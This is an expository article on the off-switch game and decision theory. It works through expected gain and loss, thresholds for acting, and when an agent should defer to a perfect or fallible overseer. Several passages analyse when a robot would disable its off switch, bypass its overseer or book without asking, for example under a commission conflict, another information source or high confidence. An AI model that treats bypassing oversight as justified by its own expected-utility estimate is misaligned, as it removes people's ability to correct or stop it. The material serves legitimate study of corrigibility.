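# Choosing between acting, deferring and doing nothing when an action may help or harm

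## The three options, and when acting beats doing nothing

An agent that doesn't know whether an action would help or harm has three options. It can act, it can defer by asking someone with the power to approve or refuse the action and abiding by the answer, or it can do nothing. A junior doctor who is considering a drug and can ask a consultant faces this choice, as does software that could spend its user's money. In decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, the usual method is to work out what each option is worth on average and take the one worth most.

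In AI safety research, the agent is a machine, and the question is whether a machine that could act alone has any reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the choice between acting, deferring and doing nothing its usual form, a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. Comparing acting with doing nothing is an older idea, and physicians use it when deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill.

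### The hotel example

The standard illustration comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch paper. A software assistant, Robbie, works for a woman called Harriet and could book her into an expensive hotel, but it is unsure how she will feel about it. Robbie thinks the net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so the average is +10. It can book the room now, withdraw from the booking, which Russell defines as worth 0 to Harriet, or explain the plan and wait for her to decide. If Robbie could only book or withdraw, it would book, with a fair chance of making Harriet unhappy.

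*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) uses the word *agent* for anything that perceives and acts, including a person, a robot, a company or even a thermostat. In this problem, the agent is the party that chooses first, here Robbie. The *overseer* is the party that may approve or refuse the action if the agent asks. In the hotel example, the overseer is Harriet, who also stands to gain or lose from the action. The overseer and the person affected can be different people, as when a consultant approves a drug that someone else will take.

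*Acting* means carrying out the action without asking. In the off-switch game, it covers every way of bypassing human oversight, including disabling the switch. *Deferring* means proposing the action, waiting, and then doing what the overseer decides. *Doing nothing*, the null action, means that the robot in the game switches itself off, or that Robbie doesn't book the hotel.

*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) defines a utility function as a rule that gives each outcome a real number, so that outcome A gets at least as high a number as outcome B exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B. These models use the human's utility. Robbie's only aim is to achieve outcomes with high utility for Harriet, but it cannot observe her utility directly.

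*Expected utility* is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Russell traces the idea to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced external quantities such as money with an internal one, utility. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from axioms. They showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. One such condition is that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

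The agent's *belief distribution* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible values of U, the utility of the action minus the utility of doing nothing. In the hotel example, U is a fixed fact about Harriet, and she knows it. The distribution from −40 to 60 describes Robbie's uncertainty about U. A better-informed assistant would have a narrower distribution for the same Harriet and the same hotel.

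### Splitting the belief at zero

Of the 100 units between −40 and 60, 60 lie above zero. So Robbie gives probability 0.6 to a gain, and the average gain, halfway between 0 and 60, is 30. The other 40 units lie below zero, which makes the probability of a loss 0.4 and the average loss 20. Multiplying each probability by its average gives two numbers:

G = 0.6 × 30 = 18

L = 0.4 × 20 = 8

The *expected gain*, G, is the probability that U is positive times the average of U when it is positive. The *expected loss*, L, is the probability that U is negative times the average of U when it is negative, written as a positive number. Acting is worth G − L, which here is +10, the same value Russell gets from the midpoint of the range.

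The identity holds for any belief. Wängberg and colleagues prove it in one line from the law of total expectation, the rule that an overall average is the sum of the averages of its parts, each weighted by that part's probability. They count the case where U is zero as a gain, which doesn't affect the result because an outcome worth zero adds zero to G.

Two variants of the example will be useful later. Russell mentions a range from −60 to 40, in which case Robbie would withdraw. Neth (2025) retells the story in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a philosophical critique of the off-switch game, and adds an assistant that is 90% sure its user wants the hotel, with a range from −10 to 90.

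| Range of U | Probability of gain | Average gain | Average loss | G | L | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| −60 to 40 | 0.4 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| −10 to 90 | 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

An agent that must either act or do nothing needs only the difference between G and L, which is the mean of its distribution over the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this holds in much of standard AI, where an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward may replace its uncertainty with the average and behave exactly as before. A hotel certain to be worth 10 and a hotel that could be worth anything from −40 to 60, with an average of 10, then call for the same choice. Russell adds that the replacement is invalid once the agent can obtain further evidence about what people want. An overseer's yes or no is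 such evidence, so an agent that can defer to an overseer needs to keep G and L separate.

### The threshold for acting

If the agent can only act or do nothing, acting is worth G − L and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should act if G exceeds L. If G and L are equal, the two options are equally good.

The same rule can be put as a test on the probability of a gain. Write p for that probability, g for the average gain and l for the average loss. Then G is pg and L is (1 − p)l, and acting is better when

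pg > (1 − p)l.

Adding pl to both sides gives p(g + l) > l, and dividing by g + l gives

p > l / (g + l).

Acting beats doing nothing when the probability of a gain exceeds the average loss divided by the sum of the average gain and the average loss. Robbie's probability of a gain is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 20 / (30 + 20) = 0.4.

The same formula arose in medicine from the question of how sure a doctor should be of a diagnosis before treating. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a methodological paper on prediction models, states that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease times the profit from treating a sick person exceeds the probability of no disease times the loss from treating a healthy one. The threshold probability of disease is therefore the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the profit. Here, "the patient has the disease" corresponds to "U is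 positive".

If the profit and the loss depend only on the drug and the disease, a doctor can use the same threshold from one patient to the next, because only the probability varies. In the hotel example, news about Harriet's tastes would change both the probability of a gain and the average sizes of the gain and the loss, so the threshold can move too. Between the first two rows of the table, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent in Robbie's position therefore does better to recompute G and L than to memorise a threshold.

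We can also work backwards from a person's treatment threshold to how they weigh the two harms. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a patient who wants treatment if the risk of disease is 5% or more. That patient is in effect treating a missed disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment, because 1 / (1 + 19) is 5%. People who can't put a number on their utilities can often say at what risk they would want treatment, and the ratio can be calculated from that. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes this weighing of harms as typically subjective and likely to vary among clinicians as well as among patients.

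### Why the likelier sign does not decide

In all three rows of the table, the action is worth taking exactly when a gain is more probable than a loss. This is a coincidence of the example and does not hold in general.

Suppose an assistant tidying its user's disk finds a folder that looks like rubbish. There is a 0.9 probability that it is rubbish, in which case deleting it is a small convenience worth +1. There is a 0.1 probability that it holds the only copy of something the user needs, in which case deleting it is worth −20. G is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and L is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so acting is worth −1.1 and the assistant should leave the folder alone, even though deleting it would probably help. To pass the threshold for acting, the probability that the folder is rubbish would have to exceed 20/21, a little over 95%.

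How sure the agent must be that acting will help depends only on the ratio of the average loss to the average gain. If the two are equal, the agent must be more than 50% sure. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold rises to 80%, at nine times it is 90%, and at ninety-nine times it is 99%. Being 90% sure therefore justifies acting only if the average loss is less than nine times the average gain.

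The same error can also keep an agent from acting when it should. A 10% chance of +20 against a 90% chance of −1 gives G = 2 and L = 0.9, so the agent should act even though the action will probably do harm. With these payoffs, acting beats doing nothing whenever the chance of benefit is above 1/21, just under 5%. The case is much like that of the patient who takes a drug against a disease she probably does not have.

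All of this depends on the sizes of the utilities, but the definition in Wängberg and colleagues constrains only their order. If the lost folder is given a utility of −2, every outcome keeps its rank, but L drops to 0.2 and deletion now looks right. Averaging needs a scale on which the gaps between utilities are meaningful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms supply one because they cover preferences between gambles as well as between plain outcomes. On that scale, a loss is 20 times the size of a gain if the user would be indifferent between leaving things as they are and a gamble with a 20 in 21 chance of the gain and a 1 in 21 chance of the loss. Solving for the probability at which the user is indifferent gives the threshold formula.

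### When the belief is a bell curve

Calculations with uniform beliefs are easy to do by hand, but this literature more often uses the normal distribution, or bell curve. It has only two parameters, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely it spreads. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a normal belief for their plots and for their analysis of fallible overseers.

G and L then have closed formulas:

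G = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

L = G − μ

Φ and φ both refer to the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. φ(x) is the height of the density curve at x, which is e^(−x²/2) / √(2π). Any spreadsheet has both functions.

The first formula follows from writing U as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal draw. U is positive when Z is greater than −μ/σ, which by symmetry has probability Φ(μ/σ). G is the average of U with negative values counted as zero, so only these draws contribute. The μ part contributes μΦ(μ/σ). The σZ part contributes σ times the integral of zφ(z) from −μ/σ upward, which equals φ(μ/σ) because the derivative of −φ(z) is zφ(z). The second formula follows because acting is worth μ on average, and that average equals G − L, so L = G − μ.

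With μ = 1 and σ = 1, Φ(1) is about 0.841 and φ(1) about 0.242, so G is about 1.083 and L about 0.083. The agent gives a loss a probability of roughly 16%, but L is low because the losses it expects are small, averaging about 0.53. If σ rises to 3 while μ stays at 1, G rises to about 1.76 and L to about 0.76. Both increase by the same amount, so their difference is still 1, and an agent that can only act or do nothing would make the same choice.

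The exact shape of the belief often doesn't matter much. The uniform belief in the hotel example has mean 10 and a standard deviation of about 28.9. A normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation gives G ≈ 17.2 and L ≈ 7.2, compared with 18 and 8 for the uniform belief.

The normal approximation is poor for lopsided beliefs. A bell curve is symmetric about its mean, so it makes a gain likelier than a loss exactly when μ is positive. It therefore cannot represent the deleted folder, where a gain is likely but μ is negative. A normal curve with that case's correct mean of −1.1 and standard deviation of 6.3 gives a probability of gain of about 43% instead of 90%, G ≈ 2.0 instead of 0.9, and L ≈ 3.1 instead of 2. The verdict on acting is still correct because the mean is right, but any later calculation that uses G by itself will also be wrong. Wängberg and colleagues object that normal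 beliefs are often not a natural assumption, and they work with arbitrary distributions. Their objection seems right for actions with a small usual benefit and a rare disaster.

### Choosing the zero

Every figure so far depends on what counts as zero. U is the utility if the agent acts minus the utility if it does nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give switching off the value 0 "without loss of generality". This is valid for comparing the options, because subtracting the utility of doing nothing from every outcome lowers the expected utility of all three options by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But if the agent assigns 0 to doing nothing without working out what would follow, and doesn't subtract that utility from the other outcomes, the answer can be reversed.

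The value of booking the expensive hotel depends on where Harriet would sleep if Robbie did nothing. The hotel's value to her ranges from −40 to 60. If she would find herself a cheaper room, worth +20 on the same scale, then U runs from −60 to 40, acting is worth −10, and Robbie should do nothing. If she would spend the night on a station bench, worth −30, then U runs from −10 to 90 and acting is worth 40. These two cases are the second and third rows of the table. Russell and Neth present those ranges as different beliefs about the user's tastes, but changing the fallback produces all three rows with the same hotel and the same tastes. An assistant that valued the cheaper room at 0 instead of +20 would book the hotel when it should not.

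The mistake is most dangerous where inaction does harm, because "nothing" sounds safe. Russell mentions an autonomous car whose passenger, a naughty two-year-old, should not be able to switch it off in the middle of the freeway. His point concerns unreliable overseers, but the example also depends on the danger to a stationary car on a freeway. In a version with invented numbers, the probability of a steering fault is 0.05. Driving on to the next exit is worth 0 if the steering is sound and −100 if it is faulty, while stopping in the lane is worth −30 either way. If the designers score the stop as 0, driving on has no upside, G is 0, L is 5, and the car stops. Measured against the stop's true value of −30, driving on is worth +30 when the steering is sound and −70 when it is faulty. G is then 28.5 and L is 3.5, so the car should carry on, by a margin of 25.

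Doing nothing is also ambiguous when a machine is already moving, because it could mean cutting the engine or continuing on the present course. One of these has to be the null action. The other is then an action with its own U, as is pulling over to the hard shoulder if there is one.

Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model of medical decisions, as *The threshold model revisited* describes it, starts from four utilities: treated and ill, treated and well, untreated and ill, and untreated and well. Because being untreated and ill has its own utility, the harm of leaving an ill patient untreated can't simply be assumed to be zero. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* then defines the benefit of treatment as the difference between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease, and the harm as the difference between not treating and treating a patient who does not, so each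 comparison holds the patient's disease state fixed.

Staying within a single state matters more than it might appear. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, and we score her health out of 100 (these numbers are also invented). The last three columns give U for treating her, measured from three different zero points.

| | Untreated | Treated | Zero: the same patient untreated | Zero: full health, 100 | Zero: average untreated patient, 88 |
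|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill (0.2) | 40 | 80 | +40 | −20 | −8 |
| Well (0.8) | 100 | 95 | −5 | −5 | +7 |
| G | | | 8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| L | | | 4 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Value of treating | | | 4 | −8 | 4 |

The first of these zeros is the correct one, and it favours treatment. Measuring from full health counts the disease's damage as harm from the treatment. This changes the ill patient's entry from +40 to −20 and makes treatment appear harmful in every case.

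Using the average untreated patient as the zero is a subtler mistake. It gives the right value for treating, because the average benefit of treatment is the treated average minus the untreated average, so a doctor choosing only between treating and not treating would never notice the error. But it shows a loss for the ill patient, whom the drug helps, and a gain for the well one, whom it harms. A consultant who knows which patient is in the bed will approve the drug only for the ill patient, so a junior doctor relying on that last column would expect approval in the wrong cases.

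## Deferring to an overseer who always judges correctly

An agent that can ask before acting has to calculate the expected utility of acting, deferring and doing nothing. The calculation is easiest when the overseer never makes a mistake, which is the case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider first. They conclude that deferring is then never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the agent has any real doubt about whether the action would help or harm.

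### The shutdown problem

The off-switch game responds to an older argument about why machines might resist being turned off by a person. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist unless its designers took special precautions. The short version, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), is that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off. Staying on is a means to almost any goal, so on this argument a machine would resist even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Others had replied that it would resist only if someone did.

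In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a way to modify a robot's utility function so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Indifference is a weak safeguard, because the robot would disable the switch if doing so offered even a small advantage.

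*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the problem of shutting down a machine as three requirements. The machine should turn off safely when someone activates its shutdown mechanism, neither block nor trigger that mechanism itself, and otherwise pursue its objectives effectively.

### The moves and the payoffs

In the off-switch game the robot moves first and chooses among the three options. If it defers, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead. The payoffs are:

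| Robot's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The human's decision affects the outcome only in the middle row. Each cell holds one number because the two players share the goal of maximising the human's utility. They differ only in that the human knows U and the robot does not.

The model assumes that the human cannot write down her utility function for the robot to follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an off switch could be useful even if she were able to, because the robot might know her preferences perfectly and still not know some fact about the world that makes its plan disastrous.

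Deferring can be better than both acting and doing nothing only if the human's answer depends on U. If a random event, such as a lightning strike, stopped the robot with the same probability whatever U was, waiting would be worth some fraction of the value of acting. It could then never be worth more than the better of acting and doing nothing. If Harriet answered Robbie by tossing a coin, asking her would be worth 5, half the value of booking outright. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference that Soares and colleagues found.

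### Theorem 1

Suppose Harriet approves the booking if U is zero or more and refuses it if U is negative. If the hotel is worth +25 to her, she approves and deferring yields 25. If it is worth −25, she refuses and deferring yields 0. For every value of U, deferring yields the larger of U and zero.

To get the expected utility of deferring, we average that payoff over Robbie's belief. The positive values of U contribute their probability times their average, which is G. The negative values contribute nothing, because Harriet refuses in all those cases. So the three options are worth:

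Deferring: G

Acting: G − L

Doing nothing: 0

Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats doing nothing by G. The *margin of deferring*, Δ, is the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better of the other two options:

Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

If the agent would otherwise act, the overseer helps only by refusing bad actions, which saves L on average. If the agent would otherwise do nothing, the overseer helps only by approving good actions, which adds G.

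Both parts of Theorem 1 in the off-switch paper follow from this formula. The margin is never negative, because neither G nor L can be negative. It is strictly positive if the agent assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

The published formula for Δ has a small error: it multiplies the average loss by the probability that U is zero or less, instead of the probability that U is below zero. These probabilities are equal for a continuous belief, such as a bell curve, but they can differ otherwise. If an action has a 50% chance of making no difference, a 25% chance of being worth +4 and a 25% chance of being worth −2, then G is 1 and L is 0.5, so Δ is 0.5. The published formula gives a loss term of 1.5 and a Δ of 1.

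For the hotel, the results are:

| Range of U | Acting | Doing nothing | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the first row, Harriet's power to refuse raises the expected utility from 10 to 18. In the second row, which describes Neth's confident assistant, she refuses only one time in ten, and each refusal avoids an average loss of 5. Asking still raises the expected utility, but only by 0.5.

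In the third row, Robbie expects the booking to do harm but should propose it anyway, because Harriet will turn it down if it is bad. The same goes for the folder that is probably rubbish, where deleting it outright is worth −1.1 and asking first is worth 0.9. An agent in this model has reason to propose any action with some chance of helping, however slim. A real user would soon tire of so many proposals, but the model doesn't count the time she spends reviewing them.

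### How the margin depends on the belief

We can also write Δ in terms of two averages. G + L is the average size of U, ignoring its sign. G − L is the mean, μ. The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus half of the gap between them, so

Δ = ½ × (average of |U| − |μ|).

Deferring is much better than either acting or doing nothing when the action is likely to help a lot or harm a lot, but the agent can't tell which.

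Moving the mean away from zero shrinks the margin. From the first row of the table to the second, the range stays 100 wide but its midpoint moves from 10 to 40, so the part below zero shrinks from 40 units to 10. The probability of a loss and the average loss both fall to a quarter of what they were, so L falls to a sixteenth, from 8 to 0.5.

Widening the range while keeping the midpoint at 10 increases the margin. If the range runs from −90 to 110, the probability of a loss is 0.45 and the average loss is 45, which gives a margin of 20.25. If the range runs from 0 to 20, no loss is possible and the margin is zero.

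For a normal belief with standard deviation σ, the formulas for G and L give

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

When the mean is zero, Δ is about 0.4σ. With σ fixed at 1, it falls to about 0.29 at a mean of 1/4 and 0.13 at a mean of 3/4. Differentiating the formula shows that Δ increases with σ at the rate φ(μ/σ), which is always positive, and decreases with |μ| at the rate Φ(−|μ|/σ), which is the probability that the agent's unaided choice is wrong. The agent therefore gains little from asking when its best guess is nearly always right.

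The robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about the sign of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for normal beliefs and conclude that the more uncertain the robot is, the stronger its incentive to defer. This is correct for normal beliefs with a fixed mean, but variance is a poor guide in general. Suppose a free raffle ticket has a 1% chance of winning 100 and otherwise wins nothing. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 10, but taking the ticket can't do harm, so Δ is zero. A gamble with even odds of +3 and −1 has the same mean, a standard deviation of only 2, and a Δ of 0.5.

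A more careful version of the claim holds for every belief. If we add noise to U that averages zero whatever the value of U, the mean stays the same and Δ can't fall. Noise that never carries U across zero leaves Δ unchanged, and noise that does can only increase G and L. But the same paper finds that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants achieves less for its user, so this result doesn't mean that designers should add doubt freely.

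### When the agent is certain

Corollary 1 covers a robot that believes it knows U exactly. The formula in its proof appears to have its two cases swapped, so deriving the result from scratch is safer.

Call the known value u, and let q be the probability that the overseer approves the action. Deferring is worth qu.

If u is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth u, so the margin is qu − u, or −(1 − q)u. If u is negative, the best alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, so the margin is qu. The margin is never positive, and it is zero only if the overseer is certain to judge correctly, approving the action when u is positive and refusing it when u is negative.

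For example, suppose Robbie is sure that the hotel is worth +10 and thinks Harriet will approve it with probability 0.9. Asking is worth 9 and booking is worth 10, so Δ is −1. The printed formula gives +9, which is impossible, because 10 is the most that anyone could get from this decision and Robbie can get it without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless state the right conclusion: for a robot that is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational. (If u is exactly zero, every option is worth the same and her answer doesn't matter.)

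A robot that is certain how good an action is gains nothing by asking, even if its overseer is perfect. Its margin is zero, so it is indifferent about whether to ask, like the robot of Soares and colleagues. The same is true of a robot that is unsure how good an action is but sure that it is good. If Robbie believed that the hotel was worth somewhere between 20 and 60, L and Δ would both be zero.

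*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching result in a version where the human signals her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from the signal. The robot never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational, but when her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper advises against building such systems on machine learning models that ignore their own uncertainty.

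A robot that is wrongly certain an action is worth +10 is dangerous because it expects to gain nothing by asking the overseer, who would correct it.

### Deferring and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to a result in decision theory that free information never lowers expected utility. The usual reference is a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and to a note that Frank Ramsey left unpublished, which later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

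Good compares choosing now with learning the answer to a question and then choosing from the same options. Take whichever option looks best now. Its expected utility is an average, over the possible answers, of what it would be worth given each answer. Someone who learns the answer can still pick that option every time and do just as well. If some answer makes a different option better, she can switch and do better. In symbols, with E standing for an answer and f for an option,

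Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f).

The sum runs over the answers and each maximum is taken over the options.

Robbie does not know whether U is negative. Booking either way is worth 10, and booking only if U is not negative is worth 18.

The result holds only under certain conditions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects it as a claim about information in general. According to Neth, the agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule, which replaces each probability with the probability given what it has learned. The information must also be free in the strong sense that learning it changes neither the options nor the utilities. Neth notes that a proposal from an assistant might change what its user wants, in which case even a question that takes no time isn't free in this sense.

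In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Howard works out how much information can be worth by imagining a clairvoyant who can reveal any unknown quantity. His example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without the clairvoyant's help, the best bid is 5/4 and the expected profit is 27/96.

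Learning its own cost from the clairvoyant raises the company's expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid raises it by 27/96, which doubles it. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide as the cost's, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it more effectively, bidding just below its rival when that is profitable and staying out when it isn't.

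Howard's measure, the *value of perfect information*, equals Δ for an agent choosing between acting and doing nothing. An agent who knows U gets the larger of U and 0, which averages G, while one who doesn't can expect the larger of G − L and 0. *The value of information*, a set of lecture notes, equivalently defines it as the expected loss from the best uninformed decision, compared with what a fully informed person would have done. Robbie's best uninformed decision is to book, which has an expected loss of L, or 8.

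Howard points out that no real investigation can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer. So no overseer's answer can be worth more than 8 to Robbie, and min(G, L) gives a quick check on whether asking is worth considering.

Harriet reveals only whether U is negative, which is all Robbie needs when the alternative is worth 0. With more alternatives, her answer can be less useful than knowing U exactly. Suppose Robbie could also book a guest house that is certain to be worth 5. If it asks about the hotel and books the guest house after a refusal, the expected utility is 18 + 0.4 × 5 = 20. Knowing U would raise this to 20.125. Harriet is asked only whether the hotel is better than nothing, so she also approves it when it is worth between 0 and 5 and the guest house would be better.

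Deferring differs from learning mainly in who makes the final choice, a point Neth stresses. In Good's theorem, the person who learns the answer then decides, and may ignore it. An agent that defers can't ignore the overseer's decision, so if she refuses, the action doesn't happen. With a perfect overseer, who chooses makes no difference, because an agent that learned the sign of U and then chose for itself would do what she decides.

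If the overseer's answers can be wrong, learning them still cannot lower the agent's expected utility. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's argument for this to people whose evidence is itself uncertain. Deferring can lower expected utility, because the agent must carry out the answer even when it has good reason to think the answer mistaken. So Theorem 1 depends more on the overseer's perfect judgement than the comparison with free information suggests.

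### What the theorem assumes

*The agent and the overseer share a goal.* Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this assumption, so in their account misalignment arises only because nobody can specify in advance a reward function that produces the right behaviour in every situation. Economists study a similar problem between companies and employees, whose interests differ from the start.

The result can still hold when the robot has a modest conflict of interest. Suppose the hotel pays Robbie a commission, which Robbie values at c on the same scale as Harriet's utility and adds to it. Booking outright is then worth 10 + c to Robbie, and asking is worth 18 + 0.6c. Robbie still asks if c is below 20, which is the average harm that a refusal prevents. If c is above 20, Robbie books without asking. A robot that cared only about the commission would never have a reason to ask.

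Assuming that the overseer always judges correctly means assuming that she knows what the robot is proposing, what would follow from it and how much she would like the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a strong assumption that is untenable in many situations, and they go on to analyse cases where the human makes mistakes.

If the overseer always judges correctly, deferring gives strong protection against errors in the robot's own beliefs. Theorem 1 compares expected utilities calculated from those beliefs, but the actual result of deferring to a perfect overseer is the larger of zero and the true U, however badly the robot has estimated it. The robot only needs to give nonzero probability to U being positive and to U being negative, so its designers don't have to supply an accurate prior (the belief it starts with). Neth argues that this is the main attraction of the model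 and that it disappears once the overseer's signals can mislead.

The robot's choice depends on what it believes about the overseer. If it wrongly believes that she always judges correctly, it will defer to her and carry out her mistakes.

In the model, neither the robot nor the human loses anything while the robot asks and waits. Disabling the switch also carries no penalty, though the paper mentions adding one as a possible extension. The confident assistant's margin is only 0.5, so even a slight loss from asking would reverse its choice.

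*The overseer is the only source of information.* Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an important limitation. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

Within the model's other assumptions, this could at most produce a tie, because a perfect overseer already achieves the best possible result of choosing between acting and doing nothing, which is the larger of U and zero every time. But a tie removes the robot's positive incentive to leave the switch alone. If the other source were as accurate as the human and slightly quicker to consult, the robot would prefer to bypass her.

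The off-switch game also differs from an ordinary emergency stop because the robot's reason to defer depends on what it can learn from the human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the shutdown command as a stop whose utility does not depend on the current task. In the off-switch game, the robot accepts shutdown because the human's decision is evidence that this particular action would be bad. If the robot already knew everything it could learn from her decision, it would have no such reason to accept shutdown.

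*There is only one decision.* Robbie makes one choice, Harriet may respond, and the game ends. Over a series of decisions, Robbie would learn about Harriet's tastes from her answers, and as it became less uncertain, it would gain less by asking again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* still lists the repeated version as an open question eight years later. The original paper compares its game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a simple model of more complicated situations, including ones with many humans and machines, deception or physical coercion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they believe the central lesson carries over to those situations, but Theorem 1 does not prove this.

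## Deferring to an overseer who makes mistakes

A real overseer sometimes refuses an action that would have helped and sometimes approves one that does harm. The approval rate for good actions, a+, is the probability that she approves when U is positive, and the approval rate for bad actions, a−, is the probability that she approves when U is negative. The perfect overseer of Theorem 1 has a+ = 1 and a− = 0. In a diagnostic test, a+ corresponds to the sensitivity and a− to the false-positive rate.

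### The range in which deferring is best

An agent that defers keeps the gains from the good actions she approves and suffers the losses from the bad ones she approves. Suppose for now that she is no likelier to refuse a small gain than a large one, and no likelier to approve a small loss than a large one. Then the three options are worth:

Deferring: a+G − a−L

Acting: G − L

Doing nothing: 0

Deferring beats doing nothing when a+G is greater than a−L. It beats acting when the losses she prevents, (1 − a−)L, exceed the gains she blocks, (1 − a+)G. Rearranging both conditions gives a range for the ratio of the expected gain to the expected loss:

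a−/a+ < G/L < (1 − a−)/(1 − a+)

The agent should defer inside the range, act without asking above it, and do nothing below it. For a perfect overseer, the range runs from zero to infinity, which is the result in Theorem 1.

The margin of deferring is the smaller of the two advantages, and with a fallible overseer it can be negative:

Δ = min(a+G − a−L, (1 − a−)L − (1 − a+)G)

In the original hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so G/L is 2.25. If Harriet approves 90% of the bookings she would like and 20% of those she wouldn't, asking is best when G/L is between 0.22 and 8, so Robbie should ask. Asking is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.2 × 8 = 14.6, compared with 10 for booking outright. If her rates are 70% and 40%, the range shrinks to between 0.57 and 2. Asking is then worth only 9.4, so Robbie should book without asking, even though Harriet still approves good bookings much more often than bad ones.

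| Range of U | G/L | Acting | Deferring, rates 0.9 and 0.2 | Deferring, rates 0.7 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 2.25 | 10 | 14.6 | 9.4 |
| −60 to 40 | 0.44 | −10 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| −10 to 90 | 81 | 40 | 36.35 | 28.15 |

The confident assistant in the last row should book without asking in both cases. Harriet's refusals could prevent an average loss of at most 0.5, but when she approves 90% of good bookings and 20% of bad ones, her mistaken refusals lose the assistant 4.05 on average. If she still approved 20% of bad bookings, she would have to approve more than 99% of good ones for asking to be worthwhile.

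In the middle row, Robbie would do nothing if it couldn't ask. Asking the better judge gives an expected gain of 3.6, but asking the worse one gives an expected loss because she approves too many bad bookings. Asking can also lead to an expected loss with the folder that is probably rubbish, where G is 0.9 and L is 2. If the user clicks "yes" to every harmless deletion and to half of the disastrous ones, asking is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the assistant should leave the folder alone without asking.

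### Why both answers have to count

A "yes" from the overseer multiplies G/L by a+/a−, and a "no" multiplies it by (1 − a+)/(1 − a−). An agent free to choose after hearing her answer would act if the new ratio was above 1 and do nothing if it was below 1. Deferring is best exactly when G/L is in the range where a "yes" would put it above 1 and a "no" would put it below 1.

With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a "yes" multiplies the ratio by 4.5 and a "no" divides it by 8. The hotel's ratio of 2.25 becomes about 10 after a "yes" and 0.28 after a "no", so Robbie would follow either answer even if it didn't have to. The confident assistant's ratio of 81 is still about 10 after a "no", so it would book anyway if it could. A commitment to obey her therefore lowers its expected utility.

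An agent that maximises expected utility defers only when it expects to agree with whatever the overseer decides, which is a weaker kind of obedience than "defer" suggests.

Cross-multiplying shows that the lower end of the range is below the upper end only if a+ is greater than a−. If the two rates are equal, the overseer's answer does not depend on the sign of U, both ends are 1, and deferring is never strictly best.

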